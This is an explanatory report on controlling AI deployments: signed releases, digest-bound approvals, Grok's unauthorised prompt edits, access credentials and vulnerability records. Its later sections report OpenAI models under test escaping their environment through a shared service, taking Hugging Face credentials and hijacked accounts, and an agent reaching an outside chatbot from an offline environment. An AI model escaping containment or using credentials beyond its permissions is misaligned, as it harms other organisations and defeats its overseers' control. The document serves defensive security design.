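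### Safe models and honest signers

A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular key or identity signed these exact files, but not that the model is safe. If the person who trained Origin's harmful adapter had signed it with a key the firm trusted, the adapter would have passed every check described above.

Publishers can add further signed claims about how they made a model or how well it scored on a test. The signature shows who made the claim, but it is no evidence that the claim is true. CoSAI suggests that users who discover a false claim should trust its author less. This gives reputable publishers a reason to be honest, but it does little to protect the first users a publisher deceives.

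An honest publisher may also sign something harmful by mistake. In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, intruders inserted malicious code into the company's software before it was signed, and customers' systems accepted the update because its signature was valid. A firm serving models therefore needs to scan them for malicious code as well as check their signatures. It also needs to test how the models behave, since the scan will not find harmful behaviour in the weights.

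Thieves can misuse a signer's identity too. Sigstore can record signatures in a public log whose entries nobody can remove, so publishers can check it for signatures they did not make. The log helps only if someone watches it, and servers may already have loaded the model by the time anyone notices a false signature.

The firm still has to decide whose signature counts as approval for a release. It also needs a way to reject old releases, because release 7's signature stays valid after someone finds a flaw in it.

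## Does approval cover everything that changes a model's behaviour?

Many organisations review new weights carefully but let engineers edit prompts, filters and routing rules like any other setting. If the example firm works this way, its approver has approved only one of the ten parts of release 8, and an engineer can later change the other nine without approval.

A small edit to a filter threshold can let many more dangerous requests reach a model without changing its weights or their approval. Suppose the firm's safety classifier scores each request from 0 to 1 and blocks those above 0.5. After complaints about refused requests, an engineer raises the threshold to 0.9. The fleet handles 43.2 million requests a day. If one request in 10,000 is dangerous, and the change cuts the share of these that the classifier blocks from 95% to 60%, the number that reach the model rises from 216 a day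 to 1,728.

Weights arguably need different treatment from prompts. New weights can change everything about a model at once and take a long time to test, whereas an engineer can restore an old prompt in seconds. But quick rollback helps only after someone notices that the new prompt is wrong.

### What an approval applies to

The simplest kind of approval is a status field in the registry. In Amazon SageMaker, a commercial platform for building and serving models, a model version can be approved, rejected or pending manual approval. Operators often connect this field to their deployment software, so that marking a version as approved starts a deployment.

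The approval status applies to what the registry entry describes, mainly the model's files and the container that runs them. It does not cover a system prompt in the application's own settings or a routing rule in a gateway. It also does not guarantee that a second person looked at the model, because the engineer who trained it can approve it unless the operator restricts who can edit the status.

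Two-person sign-off prevents self-approval by requiring someone other than the proposer to approve a change. This applies Saltzer and Schroeder's two-key principle to people. The control plane should enforce the rule by comparing the two identities and refusing the change if they match.

The approver also needs to approve something that cannot change afterwards. The firm can compute a digest of the release record, D = H(record), where the record contains the digest or value of each of the ten parts. An approval is a signed statement containing D, the approver's name and an expiry date. Before a server starts release 8, the admission check recomputes D from what the server is about to run and looks for valid approvals of that exact value. If anyone adds a word to the system prompt, D changes and the old approvals no longer apply. The server has to repeat the check whenever it reloads its settings,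 or an engineer could change the prompt without approval while the server is running.

Approvals should expire because the tests behind them become outdated, for example when attackers find new ways to manipulate a model. With a 90-day limit, the firm would have to reconsider each release about four times a year. It should start each renewal early so that the assistant does not stop running because someone forgot the expiry date.

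Strict use of digests means that correcting a spelling mistake in the prompt requires a new approval, just as new weights do. Most firms will want a lighter review for minor changes and a full one for material changes, meaning those that could affect the reasons for the original approval. The person who wants a change shouldn't decide whether it is minor. A safer rule sets the level of review by which part changed, because a one-word edit to a prompt can matter more than a long one.

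The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, also says approval should cover more than a model's weights. Its *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) tells auditors to check that the approved baseline includes tokenizers and runtime settings. It also calls for providers to divide responsibility for high-impact changes, including changes to safety filters, between different people. These are instructions for auditors, so they don't show how many providers comply.

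### The changes to Grok's prompt

xAI makes Grok, a chatbot that also answers questions on the social network X. In 2025, xAI twice blamed Grok's behaviour on a prompt change that an employee should not have made.

In February, X users found a new line in Grok's system prompt that told it to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had pushed the change without asking anyone for confirmation. The company removed the line after users pointed it out. Accounts call the episode brief but don't give its exact duration.

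Babuschkin also said that code reviewers had missed the change, according to eWeek. So a review process seems to have existed, but it did not stop an edit that he later called "obviously not in line with our values" (The Decoder, 2025). VentureBeat quoted a former xAI engineer who publicly asked whether people could change the prompt without review.

The second change came at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, when someone altered the prompt of the bot that replies to posts on X, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* describes users who asked about a baseball player's salary or the renaming of HBO's streaming service and got replies about claims of "white genocide" in South Africa. The behaviour continued for several hours, according to Platformer.

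In its statement, which VentureBeat reproduces, xAI wrote that someone had bypassed its review process for prompt changes. It did not name the person or explain how they did it. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub and to add checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review. It also set up a team to watch for bad answers around the clock.

These two failures need different remedies. An admission check tied to the prompt's digest could have stopped the May change, because no approval would have matched the new text, provided the person making the change could not also switch off the check. The check would have done little in February if the reviewers who missed the problem had also signed the digest. Making the prompt visible helped in February because users found the line, but Grok was already following it by then. Publishing a prompt also helps only if it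 is the one in use.

A third incident, two months later, came from an update that xAI did not describe as unauthorised. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, a change to code upstream of Grok reactivated deprecated instructions, and Grok then posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler. According to xAI's explanation, reproduced in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the update was live for 16 hours, although staff noticed bad replies the next morning. xAI tested the instructions separately and traced the behaviour to a few lines, including an instruction not to be afraid to offend politically correct people. NDTV reports that the company said the cause was independent of the underlying language model.

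Someone reviewing that update might have seen only a change to code, although the important change was to the instructions the code passed to the model. The firm should therefore have its software assemble the complete prompt before asking people to approve it. Where parts of the prompt differ for every request, such as the date or the user's question, the firm can approve the fixed text together with the code that fills in the rest.

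### What SAGE requires before a release goes live

*SAGE* (Eslamimehr, 2026) proposes a release record that covers much more than weights. A single digest binds the model, prompt, tools and routing. The record also lists test results, risk limits, unresolved problems, an expiry date, and monitoring and rollback arrangements. Independent approvers for security and safety sign it. After a material change, the release loses its admission and needs new tests and signatures.

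A release may go live only if

valid signatures ∧ t < t_exp ∧ O = ∅ ∧ A ∧ M ∧ R ∧ S ∧ X ∧ (q̄_d ≤ β_d for every d).

∧ means "and", so every condition must hold. The current time t must be earlier than the expiry date t_exp, and the list O of problems that block release must be empty. A, M, R, S and X are yes-or-no statements that access controls, monitoring, rollback, security review and approval are in place. The last condition covers six domains of harm: cyberattacks, dangerous materials such as biological agents, violence, fraud, disinformation and harassment. For each domain d, q̄_d is the risk the evidence supports and β_d is the highest risk allowed.

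Checking each domain separately prevents good results in one from hiding bad results in another. Suppose the firm sets every limit at 0.1%. Release 8 has a risk of 0.01% in each of five domains and 0.5% in the sixth. The average is 0.092%, which would pass, but SAGE's rule rejects the release.

The rule works only if the firm can estimate q̄_d. One cautious method is to use the highest failure rate that is still plausible after testing. If the model gives no harmful answers to n independently chosen test prompts, the upper limit at 95% confidence is

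1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The firm would need about 3,000 clean results in each domain to support a limit of 0.1%, or 18,000 in total. One of its servers could generate those answers in 24 minutes, but judging them would probably take much longer. Eslamimehr warns that evidence does not automatically apply to a new version, prompt, set of tools or routing rule.

The people who write the record still have a lot of influence. The admission check can confirm that the approvers signed a value of q̄_d, but not that the value is correct, and raising β_d can turn a failing release into a passing one. SAGE forbids its automatic controller from changing the limits, but people still set them, so the firm should give that job to someone outside the team that wants to launch.

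Eslamimehr checked the release rules with PRISM, a program that examines every state a small mathematical model can reach. In the model, which had eight states and eleven transitions, a release could be active only if it met every requirement, and it became inactive when its record expired or changed. This is evidence that the rules are consistent with one another. The signing, review and rollback services exist only as specifications, so nobody has tested whether an insider could get around them.

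The paper also reports how ten GPT, Claude and Gemini models answered 84 prompts, but this experiment did not test the release process. Only 36 of the prompts were direct requests for harmful help, or about six per domain. Even a model that refused all six could have a true failure rate of up to 39% by the formula above. Only 449 of 1,588 attempts to have another AI model grade the answers succeeded, so many answers went ungraded. Eslamimehr accepts that results like these cannot justify a release by themselves.

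### Changing policy as data at PayPal

*Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) describes the gateway through which PayPal's staff and applications call AI models. The gateway treats policy as something to check and approve. In September 2026 it served more than 12,000 developers and handled about 200 billion tokens a day across more than 100 models.

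PayPal's engineers originally wrote the routing choices into the gateway's code, so every new model required a software deployment. They moved the models, prices and rules into a database, where administrators now edit them. The software checks each change before accepting it, and rejects errors such as a negative price or a monthly spending limit that is not higher than the weekly one. If an updated set of rules fails to load, the gateway keeps the last version that worked.

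Checks of this kind might well have caught the blank fields that crashed Google's Service Control in June 2025. They are less useful against a change that is valid but a bad idea, such as a line telling a chatbot to ignore certain sources.

The database also rejects edits based on an outdated version. Suppose two administrators open version 12 of a rule, and one tightens it and saves version 13. If the other then tries to save an edit to version 12, the system rejects it so that it can't silently undo the tighter rule. An approval can likewise be limited to the exact changes the reviewer saw. If someone edits the proposal during the review, the system detects the difference.

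A new model starts out staged, which means the gateway lists it internally but sends it no requests until an administrator enables a deployment for it. The administrator can then restrict the model to named users, with a spending limit and an end date, before opening it to everyone.

New rules can start in shadow mode, where the gateway applies them to real requests and logs what it would have done, but does not block anything. An administrator can then see from the log whether a rule would accidentally cut off a large number of users.

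The firm could test a new system prompt in a similar way, but this would take more computing because each sampled request would need a second answer. Copying 1% of its traffic would produce five extra requests a second, less than half of one server's normal load. The firm would have to switch off or simulate the second model's tools, or the assistant might send the same email twice. If users rate 80% of answers as good, the firm would need about 3,000 graded answers from each version for an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 77%. Collecting the answers would take ten minutes, so grading would again take most of the time.

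PayPal's approval process covers fewer changes than its validation does. It applies to changes that business units make to their spending limits. The system approves some of these automatically; only platform administrators can decide the rest, and nobody can approve their own request. When platform administrators add a model or change a company-wide rule, the system validates and logs the change, but Sasidharan and colleagues describe no requirement for a second person to approve it, so a department's budget may get more scrutiny than the choice of model.

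The paper is good evidence that a large company can manage its AI policy as validated data without slowing its service much. In a benchmark of the main request path, the gateway added a median of 4 milliseconds. The paper doesn't report how many harmful changes the checks or approvals stopped, so the security benefit is harder to judge.

### OpenAI's release decisions

AI laboratories also decide whether to release a model. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers risks of severe harm, including a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident. If the risk remaining after safeguards is unacceptable, OpenAI will not deploy the model until it has reduced that risk. Otherwise, the company writes down why the risk is acceptable and describes foreseeable conditions that could invalidate the justification. Recommendations from its internal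 Safety Advisory Group and from outside experts inform that document.

In its framework, OpenAI promises to reassess a model covered by the EU's AI Act if it has good reason to think the original justification no longer holds, which might happen after a serious incident, further training that changes the model's abilities, or a new use that increases the risk. A new tool could therefore lead to reassessment even if the weights stayed the same. But someone first has to recognise that the change is important, since the framework describes no technical check that ties the approval to particular files or settings. The framework also leaves out most everyday prompt changes, because few could plausibly cause harm on the scale it covers.

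Before releasing a model, OpenAI tests whether it has reached a new level of dangerous ability, such as helping novices create known biological threats. The company treats the results of one round of tests as a lower limit on what the model can do, because users may later find better ways to draw out its abilities. It has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence.

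This approach favours caution when the evidence is unclear, but the final decision is still an overall judgement of that evidence. The framework describes a policy, so it does not show how often OpenAI has refused a release. It also gives little detail on how closely OpenAI examines a new system prompt or filter setting for a model already in use.

### Delay and careless approval

The most common complaint about approval is that it slows people down, and long lists of approvers make this worse. The Cloud Security Alliance suggests that auditors look for sign-off from research, product, security, legal and safety teams, as well as governance and ethics boards. If each of these seven groups independently had an 80% chance of replying within a day, only about one release in five would get every reply in that time.

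The example firm has a particular problem with volume. Its fifty departments each update their adapter once a week. If two central reviewers spent 20 minutes on each adapter, they would need 33 hours a week between them, before looking at a single prompt. The firm could reserve its slowest review for the changes that could do the most harm:

| Change | Review before it takes effect |
| --- | --- |
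| New weights, new tool permissions or a looser safety filter | Full tests, with approval from both safety and security staff |
| System prompt, template, sampling settings or routing rule | Automatic tests, with approval from one person other than the author |
| Adapter for one department | Automatic tests, with approval from a second person in that department |
| Switch to another release with a current approval | None |

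A more serious objection is that reviewers who see fifty routine changes a week may start to approve them without reading closely. This can leave a firm with all the delay of review and little of the protection. Review of the February change to Grok, for example, failed to catch a single, plainly worded line.

Adding reviewers helps less than it seems to. Eslamimehr gives a formula for several detectors that might all miss the same danger, and the same reasoning applies to people. Let ε be the chance that one reviewer misses a bad change, and let γ be the chance of a shared problem that makes them all miss it, such as a misleading description or pressure from a manager. With k reviewers who otherwise judge independently, the chance that all of them miss it is at most

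γ + (1 − γ)ε^k.

If ε is 20% and there is no shared problem, two reviewers miss 4% of bad changes. If γ is 10%, the limit rises to 13.6%, and a third reviewer lowers it only to 10.7%. The firm would gain more from choosing a second reviewer who reports to a different manager and works from the actual text of the change.

The firm can also measure how carefully people review changes. It could occasionally submit a harmful change that looks harmless, with a safeguard to stop it from reaching users, and record whether the reviewers object. If they approve eight out of twenty such changes, their approval gives little assurance that a change is safe. Even attentive reviewers can miss faults that don't show up in the evidence they are given. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4o update in 2025 passed its tests before release, as did the Claude Code instruction that Anthropic later withdrew.

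### Emergency changes

Some changes cannot wait for a second person to approve them. If the assistant starts revealing customers' data at 3 a.m., the engineer on duty has to act at once. Urgent changes are also risky, as Cloudflare's outage of December 5, 2025, showed.

Approving a small set of emergency actions in advance can reduce the risk. SAGE's controller can lower usage limits, disable tools, switch to a signed fallback or restore an approved release. It cannot approve a new release, and returning to normal service requires a new release record. Under a similar rule, the firm's engineer could turn off the assistant's database access immediately but could not give it access to another database.

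This freedom should not extend to every change that restricts the model. The February change to Grok's prompt only told the chatbot to ignore certain sources, yet it biased the answers. Emergency actions should therefore be specific switches that the firm has already tested, and should exclude free-text edits to the prompt where possible.

When no switch can handle an emergency, organisations usually allow the change first and review it afterwards. The engineer makes the change under their own name and gives a reason, and the system alerts other staff immediately. The change lapses after a fixed time unless a second person approves it. Someone who was not involved then checks whether the emergency was real and the change did only what was necessary.

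The time limit matters because the whole fleet may be using an unreviewed setting. With a limit of four hours, up to 7.2 million answers could depend on one person's judgement. When the limit passes, returning automatically to the old settings could bring back the data leak, so the assistant should switch to a restricted mode without tools until someone approves a permanent fix.

The Cloud Security Alliance accepts retroactive approval for true emergencies and gives auditors ways to detect abuse. They can compare the list of emergency changes with incident logs and monitoring alerts, which may reveal unrecorded changes. They can also look for repeated use of the emergency route. If a team makes a third of its prompt changes that way, its normal process is probably too slow, or people have learned to avoid it.

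Reviewers can later correct a setting, but they cannot take back an answer a user has read or reverse a payment the assistant has sent. The firm should therefore keep new tool permissions out of the emergency route, however urgent the request seems.

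## Who needs which credentials, and for how long?

The two-person rule for release 8 gives no protection if one engineer can log in as both author and approver, or if an intruder can copy the key that signs approvals. The firm therefore has to decide what each person and program may do, and when each permission ends.

### Dividing the work between people

The example firm could divide control of its fleet into six roles:

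| Role | May read | May write | May start | One person must not combine it with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Publisher | Release records, test results | New releases, without overwriting old ones | Tests on separate machines | Approver, security officer, auditor |
| Approver | Release records, test results, known flaws | Signed approvals | Nothing | Publisher, security officer, auditor |
| Deployer | Approved release records, server status | The release assigned to each server | Approved releases | Security officer, auditor |
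| Security officer | Release records, logs, known flaws | The vulnerability record | Security scans | Any other role |
| On-call operator | Server status, logs | Emergency switches | Approved releases already on the servers' disks | Security officer, auditor |
| Auditor | All records and logs, but no secrets | Audit reports | Nothing | Any other role |

A publisher who could also approve releases would be checking their own work, as would an auditor with a second role. The security officer needs to be separate because the vulnerability record can block a release. Someone who could both delete a flaw from that record and start releases could bring back a vulnerable old release alone. A publisher can safely also be the deployer, because the admission check refuses any release that nobody else has approved.

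Four people can fill the six roles if the publisher and the approver share deployment and on-call duty. The firm's rules require two approvers for new weights, which brings the total to five. A team of three is too small for this arrangement, but it can still have different people publish and approve, and send its logs to someone outside the team.

None of the six roles includes permission to copy the weights. The servers have to read them constantly, but people rarely need to, so the firm can treat each request from a person as an exception.

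The table leaves out whoever administers the login system. That person can assign themselves any role, so by the reachability argument they already hold all six. The firm should require two people for any role change and notify the auditor each time.

### Permissions that expire

Suppose the deployer needs two hours a month to change the fleet's settings. A standing privilege would let it make those changes during the other 718 hours too.

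With time-limited grants, the deployer requests access and gives a reason, and a second person approves. The system then grants the permission for two hours. A thief who stole the deployer's password at a random moment would have about a 0.3% chance of finding the permission active. The thief could still request a grant in the deployer's name, so the second person should confirm the request some other way, such as by phone. The thief could also wait for the next genuine grant. The firm can limit the damage by restricting each grant to the servers and settings the job requires.

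If people renew their grants out of habit, the grants become standing privileges again. The firm can compare grants with its logs and refuse to renew any that nobody used.

Emergencies need a different arrangement because the login system may be down or the second person may be asleep. The tested switches described earlier cover most cases. For the rest, many organisations keep a powerful account that nobody uses day to day. They can protect it by splitting its key mathematically among several people, so that a set number of them must combine their shares to use the account.

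Say five people hold shares of the key, and each has a 70% chance of answering the phone at 3 a.m., independently of the others. If any two shares are enough, the firm can open the account in 97% of emergencies. Requiring three lowers that to 84%. Two of five seems a sensible choice, since a thief would still have to steal from two people. Using the account should alert everyone else immediately. The firm should replace the key afterwards, because the people who used it may have kept a copy.

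### Four ways to give a program access

The firm's assistant looks up orders in a database that another company hosts. That company issues the firm a key, and the forty servers need a way to use it.

The simplest way to give a program a key is to put the key in an environment variable. Every part of the program can then read the key, and so can many of the programs it launches. An intruder on the server can copy the key and use it from anywhere until the firm replaces it.

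A key store is a separate service that keeps secrets encrypted, checks who is requesting them and logs each request. Each server fetches the key when needed. The firm can then replace the key in one place without restarting forty servers, and can see which servers fetched it. But the key is still in the server's memory after it is fetched, where an intruder can copy it just as easily. The intruder can also fetch any other secret the store lets that server read.

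A server with a workload identity stores no key. The infrastructure that starts the program signs a short statement naming the program. The server sends this statement to the database company's login service, which checks the signature and returns a token that lasts, say, 15 minutes. The server repeats the exchange before the token expires. Akeyless, a company that sells such systems, lists several forms of this identity, including cloud roles and Kubernetes service accounts. While an intruder controls the server, they can copy the current token and request new ones, but a copied token soon stops working.

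Short-lived tokens can still carry broad permissions. In the Vertex AI cases described earlier, the serving account's token gave access to other teams' models.

A broker makes the outside call on the server's behalf. To look up an order, for example, the server sends the broker a request. The broker checks the server's identity and the firm's rules, adds the database key, queries the database and returns the result. Because the server never holds the key, an intruder on the server can make only the kinds of request that the broker allows.

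The broker can also limit how fast data leaves. If one question in ten needs a lookup, a server makes 1.25 lookups a second. If the broker limits the server to 2.5 a second, an intruder would need more than four and a half days to collect a million customers' orders through it. An intruder with the key itself could collect them in about 17 minutes from a database that answers 1,000 lookups a second.

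| Method | What an intruder on the server can take away | How long it works after the firm removes the intruder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Environment variable | The database key | Until the firm replaces the key |
| Key store | The database key and any other secret the server may fetch | Until the firm replaces each one |
| Workload identity | A token for the database | Up to 15 minutes |
| Broker | A token for the broker | Up to 15 minutes, and only inside the firm's network |

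The last row assumes the server uses a workload identity to contact the broker. If it used a stored password instead, the intruder could steal the password and keep using the broker from any other machine on the network.

### A 90-day key and a 15-minute token

Many firms replace their keys every 90 days, which is 8,640 times as long as a 15-minute token lasts. How much safer the token is depends on how long an intruder stays, so the gain may be much smaller than that ratio.

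Let s be the time an intruder spends on the server and L the lifetime of the credential. If nobody notices the theft, the intruder can use the database for at most

s + L,

because they may copy a fresh credential just before they leave.

| Time on the server | Longest access with a 90-day key | Longest access with a 15-minute token | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 minute | 90 days | 16 minutes | 8,100 |
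| 2.5 days | 92.5 days | 2.5 days | 37 |
| 60 days | 150 days | 60 days | 2.5 |

Short-lived tokens protect very well against a quick theft or a key that someone publishes by accident. They do much less against an intruder who stays for weeks, so the firm still has to detect break-ins.

Short-lived tokens also make the assistant depend on the service that issues them. Forty servers that each need 96 tokens a day send it 3,840 requests daily. If that service fails, the assistant loses access to the order database within 15 minutes. The outages described earlier lasted between two and six hours. The assistant could still answer ordinary questions during an outage.

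This design still needs a long-lived secret, the key that the issuer uses to sign tokens. Anyone who copied that key could make tokens for every server until the firm replaced it. But the model servers don't need to read the key, so the firm can keep it somewhere much better protected than forty machines that take requests from the public.

### OpenAI's research clusters in 2024

OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024) describes how the company combined several of these measures. It covers OpenAI's research supercomputers, not the servers that handled customer requests. The main concern was the theft of unreleased model weights.

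OpenAI built a service called AccessManager to handle employees' access requests. A policy for each resource determined who could approve a request. For the storage that held model weights, more than one person had to approve. Grants for sensitive resources expired after a set period unless someone renewed them.

Employees may settle for a broad role when they can't find a narrow one that fits. OpenAI therefore had GPT-4 suggest roles for the resource an employee was looking for, and had people check the suggestions in case any were wrong.

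The company also kept secrets in key management services, where only authorised users and workloads could retrieve or change them. It limited who could trigger the software that builds and updates the clusters, because that software has access to secrets. More than one person had to approve changes to the deployed code. The company blocked outbound traffic by default, so programs could reach only the internet addresses on an approved list.

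OpenAI did not publish how long grants lasted or how many approvers they required. An outside security company had tested the environment, but OpenAI did not release the results. The account is useful as a description of the design but gives little evidence of how well it worked.

Most of these measures deal with someone who tries to take the weights. A list of approved services gives limited protection against a program that tries to escape its restrictions, because a service on the list may have wider access than the program that uses it.

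### Repairs after the July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models under test got out of their environment through a shared internal service and reached production credentials at Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Both companies then changed how they handle credentials.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials. It needed to do both because an intruder who still controls a machine can read its new keys, and one who has kept the old keys may be able to get back into a rebuilt machine. Hugging Face also began replacing other secrets as a precaution and advised its users to replace their access tokens.

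The company that issues a credential can revoke it without waiting for the holder to ask. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, recounts that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke its credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

Hugging Face also introduced stricter admission controls on its clusters, though it did not say what they check. At the example firm, such a control could block any program from starting if it requests an administrator's identity or access to the host machine's files. An intruder who broke into one program would then have access to fewer credentials.

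Earlier that month, after an outage of the shared service, OpenAI's security team had already removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, and the company had resumed its tests. By July 8, the models had found another way out. Replacing credentials ends an intruder's existing access but doesn't fix the flaws that allowed the theft.

The models also found 14 Hugging Face credentials that were publicly exposed online and still valid, all with write permission. A token that expired after 15 minutes would have been useless to anyone who found it an hour after its owner published it. Read-only credentials would have limited what the models could do.

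The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that an independent researcher found evidence of OpenAI's agents using two hijacked accounts as early as May 13, well before the July intrusion. According to the researcher, OpenAI missed this at the time. A 90-day key issued on May 13 would have worked until August 11, after the intrusion.

Short-lived tokens would probably not have stopped that intrusion by themselves. Delinea's *Every credential was a read* (2026) puts the intruder's time inside Hugging Face's infrastructure at about two and a half days. In that period, 15-minute tokens would have expired about 240 times, but an intruder who still controlled the machine could have requested a new one each time. Delinea, which sells access-management software, also notes that Hugging Face acknowledged in its timeline that it had made mistakes in its role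 permissions. Narrower permissions would have limited what each new token could do.

Besides replacing credentials, OpenAI's redesign removes shared services that might be vulnerable and reduces standing privileges, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). A shared service connects otherwise unrelated programs, so a flaw in it can give all of them the same way out.

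The company also required that breaking into a single workload or supporting service not be enough to open a path to the internet or to other internal networks. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the new design assumes that any workload, service or machine may be compromised. High-risk code runs in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network control, and further controls are meant to stop a workload from changing its own network limits.

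The example firm can check its design against this requirement by repeating the earlier reachability analysis, assuming that an intruder controls each component in turn. A broker that can contact any internet address fails the test, because an intruder who took it over would have both the firm's keys and a route to the internet. A separate firewall with different administrators could limit the broker to the order database and the few other services the assistant needs. The intruder would then have to defeat both the broker and the firewall to reach anything else.

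OpenAI is also extending its monitoring of identity systems and control planes. An alert about unusual identity-related requests prompted the investigation that uncovered the models' activity on July 19. OpenAI (2026) reports that it encrypted the prototype model that drove most of the incident and restricted researchers' access to it.

The company promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It makes sense for someone else to approve the restart, because the person who stopped an expensive run may come under pressure to resume it.

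Despite these changes, in late September an AI agent system in training reached an outside chatbot from an environment that should have had no internet access. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that, after the July incident, OpenAI had kept some connections for metrics, logging and authentication. When the company had AI agents attack its training environments, the agents found flaws in almost all of these services. OpenAI patched the software, tightened its network restrictions and resumed frontier training in October without internet access.

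A login service can therefore also become a way out of the network. The example firm can't remove it, because its servers need it to renew their tokens. The firm can run the service inside its own network, block the service's route to the internet and include it in the one-component-at-a-time test.

### Delay, concentrated keys and exceptions

A broker adds a step to every outside call. The delay is usually small, as it was with PayPal's gateway, and the broker's reliability matters more. If the broker works 99.9% of the time, the assistant loses its tools for almost nine hours a year unless the firm has a backup broker.

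OpenAI accepted an even stronger dependence for its research. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes Control Room, a central service that the company announced in November. Each research job gets an ID, and whenever a job requests model output, the inference engine checks whether the job still has permission to run. If Control Room is unavailable, the engine refuses all requests.

To handle the volume, the system caches permissions briefly, so an order to stop a job may not take effect for up to 35 seconds. At the example firm's 500 requests a second, that delay would allow up to 17,500 more answers, compared with up to 450,000 for a 15-minute token that nobody can cancel early. Refusing all requests during a failure is reasonable for experiments, which researchers can usually run again, but it would be a poor choice for the firm's assistant, which has users waiting for answers.

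A broker also puts many keys in one place, as LiteLLM's gateway did. Central login systems carry a similar risk. InfoCity's *Системы OpenAI были взломаны при помощи ИИ-моделей Anthropic* (2026) reports that security researchers used a flaw in OpenAI's single sign-on to take over employees' accounts, before OpenAI fixed it. To limit the damage from a break-in, the firm could run five brokers, each with the keys of ten departments. A stolen administrator password for one broker would then expose ten departments' keys instead of fifty, though a flaw in the software would affect all five.

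A broker is most useful when an outside service offers only long-lived keys. If the service accepts 15-minute tokens with narrow permissions, the firm may reasonably decide that a broker isn't worth the extra work.

Research is harder to restrict than a customer-facing service because researchers often can't predict which data or machines they will need. OpenAI's 2024 design allowed exceptions if other controls made up for them. After the July incident, the company acknowledged that stricter controls slowed its research. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment. In mid-August, many workloads for its upcoming Astra model were still waiting to move to more secure environments. OpenAI also estimated that its expanded monitoring of model behaviour used about 20% as much computing power as the inference it monitored.

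The new design allows exceptions for some research workloads, which may fetch live material from the internet through a controlled service, but only after OpenAI considers each case.

Exceptions need end dates as much as other permissions do. If the example firm granted three a week and never ended them, it would have 156 open after a year. If each expired after 30 days, about 13 would be open at any time, few enough for the security officer to review individually. When researchers keep renewing the same exception, the firm should replace it with a narrow permission designed for that work.

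## Who decides that a model or server is no longer fit to run?

A release can become unsafe months before its approval expires. Suppose a researcher announces a flaw in a library inside release 8's serving image. The image still passes the admission check because its files haven't changed, but the approvers didn't know about the flaw when they approved it.

The vulnerability record belongs in the control plane, which already records the release assigned to each server, so the firm can look up the affected servers without querying them. If the firm relied on each server to check its own safety, a server with an outdated list of flaws would report the wrong result, and an intruder could falsify the report.

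### From a list of components to a decision

The process starts with a bill of materials, which lists every component in a release with its version and, ideally, its digest. Without one, the firm may not know which components it runs. Field Effect's *CISA flags actively exploited Ray vulnerability* (2026) notes that Ray can be hard to find because engineers often install it as a Python package inside a larger AI environment. A firm that chose vLLM, for example, may also have Ray.

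When someone finds a flaw, they or the vendor usually publish an advisory that names the component and the affected versions. Many advisories have a CVE number. A program compares the advisories with the bill of materials and reports any matches.

An attacker may be unable to use a matched flaw, because the server may never run the part of the library that contains it. An exploitability statement, commonly written in a format called VEX, records whether the flaw applies, using one of four statuses: not affected, affected, fixed or under investigation. Someone who chooses "not affected" should give a reason, such as that an attacker cannot control the input to the faulty code.

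The flaws that still need attention in a release with digest D at time t are then

U(D, t) = M(B(D), A(t)) − N(D, t).

B(D) is the release's list of components, A(t) is the set of advisories published so far, and M finds the matches between them. N(D, t) is the set of matches that someone has judged harmless. B(D) never changes, because the digest fixes the files. A(t) grows every day, and N(D, t) can shrink when a judgement turns out to be wrong. The firm therefore has to repeat the comparison daily, even for an unchanged release.

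A false "not affected" statement can keep a dangerous release running, so the firm should treat these statements like approvals. Each should have a named author, apply to one digest and expire. A supplier's statement is useful evidence because the supplier knows the code, but the supplier has a commercial reason to play down flaws.

The two main formats for bills of materials, CycloneDX and SPDX, can both describe AI models. CycloneDX has had an entry type for machine learning models since version 1.5, released in 2023. The entry can include the model's architecture, training datasets, test results and known limitations. SPDX 3.0, released in 2024, has separate profiles for AI models and datasets and can link a model to its training data. Nearly all the AI fields are optional, so a valid file may contain little more than a name and a version. *Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and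 colleagues, 2026) lists further facts worth recording, including the base model, any merges with other models, the models that generated synthetic training data, and anyone who can still update the model after deployment.

### Ray's disputed records

All of this assumes that the advisories are right, but some are disputed. MITRE's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), which covers Ray's missing login, is tagged "disputed" and includes a note that Anyscale considers the report irrelevant. Oligo Security's *Thousands of publicly exposed Ray servers compromised* argues that the dispute led many development teams and most static scanners (programs that check software for known flaws without running it) to miss the problem while attackers were exploiting it.

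Oligo sells a competing kind of detection, but the databases support at least part of its complaint. CERT.dk's *ghsa-6wgj-66m2-xxp2* (2023) preserves an older copy of GitHub's record with an empty list of affected packages, so a scanner that relied on it had nothing to match. OSV's *Ray has arbitrary code execution via jobs submission API* (2023) shows that GitHub reviewed the record on September 30, 2025, 22 months after it first appeared, and that the record now covers every version up to 2.49.2. OSV's *CVE-2023-48022* (2023), which comes from the official CVE record, still lists only two versions.

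A scanner's answer therefore depends on which record it reads:

| Record | Ray 2.8.0 | Ray 2.40.0 | Ray 2.51.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
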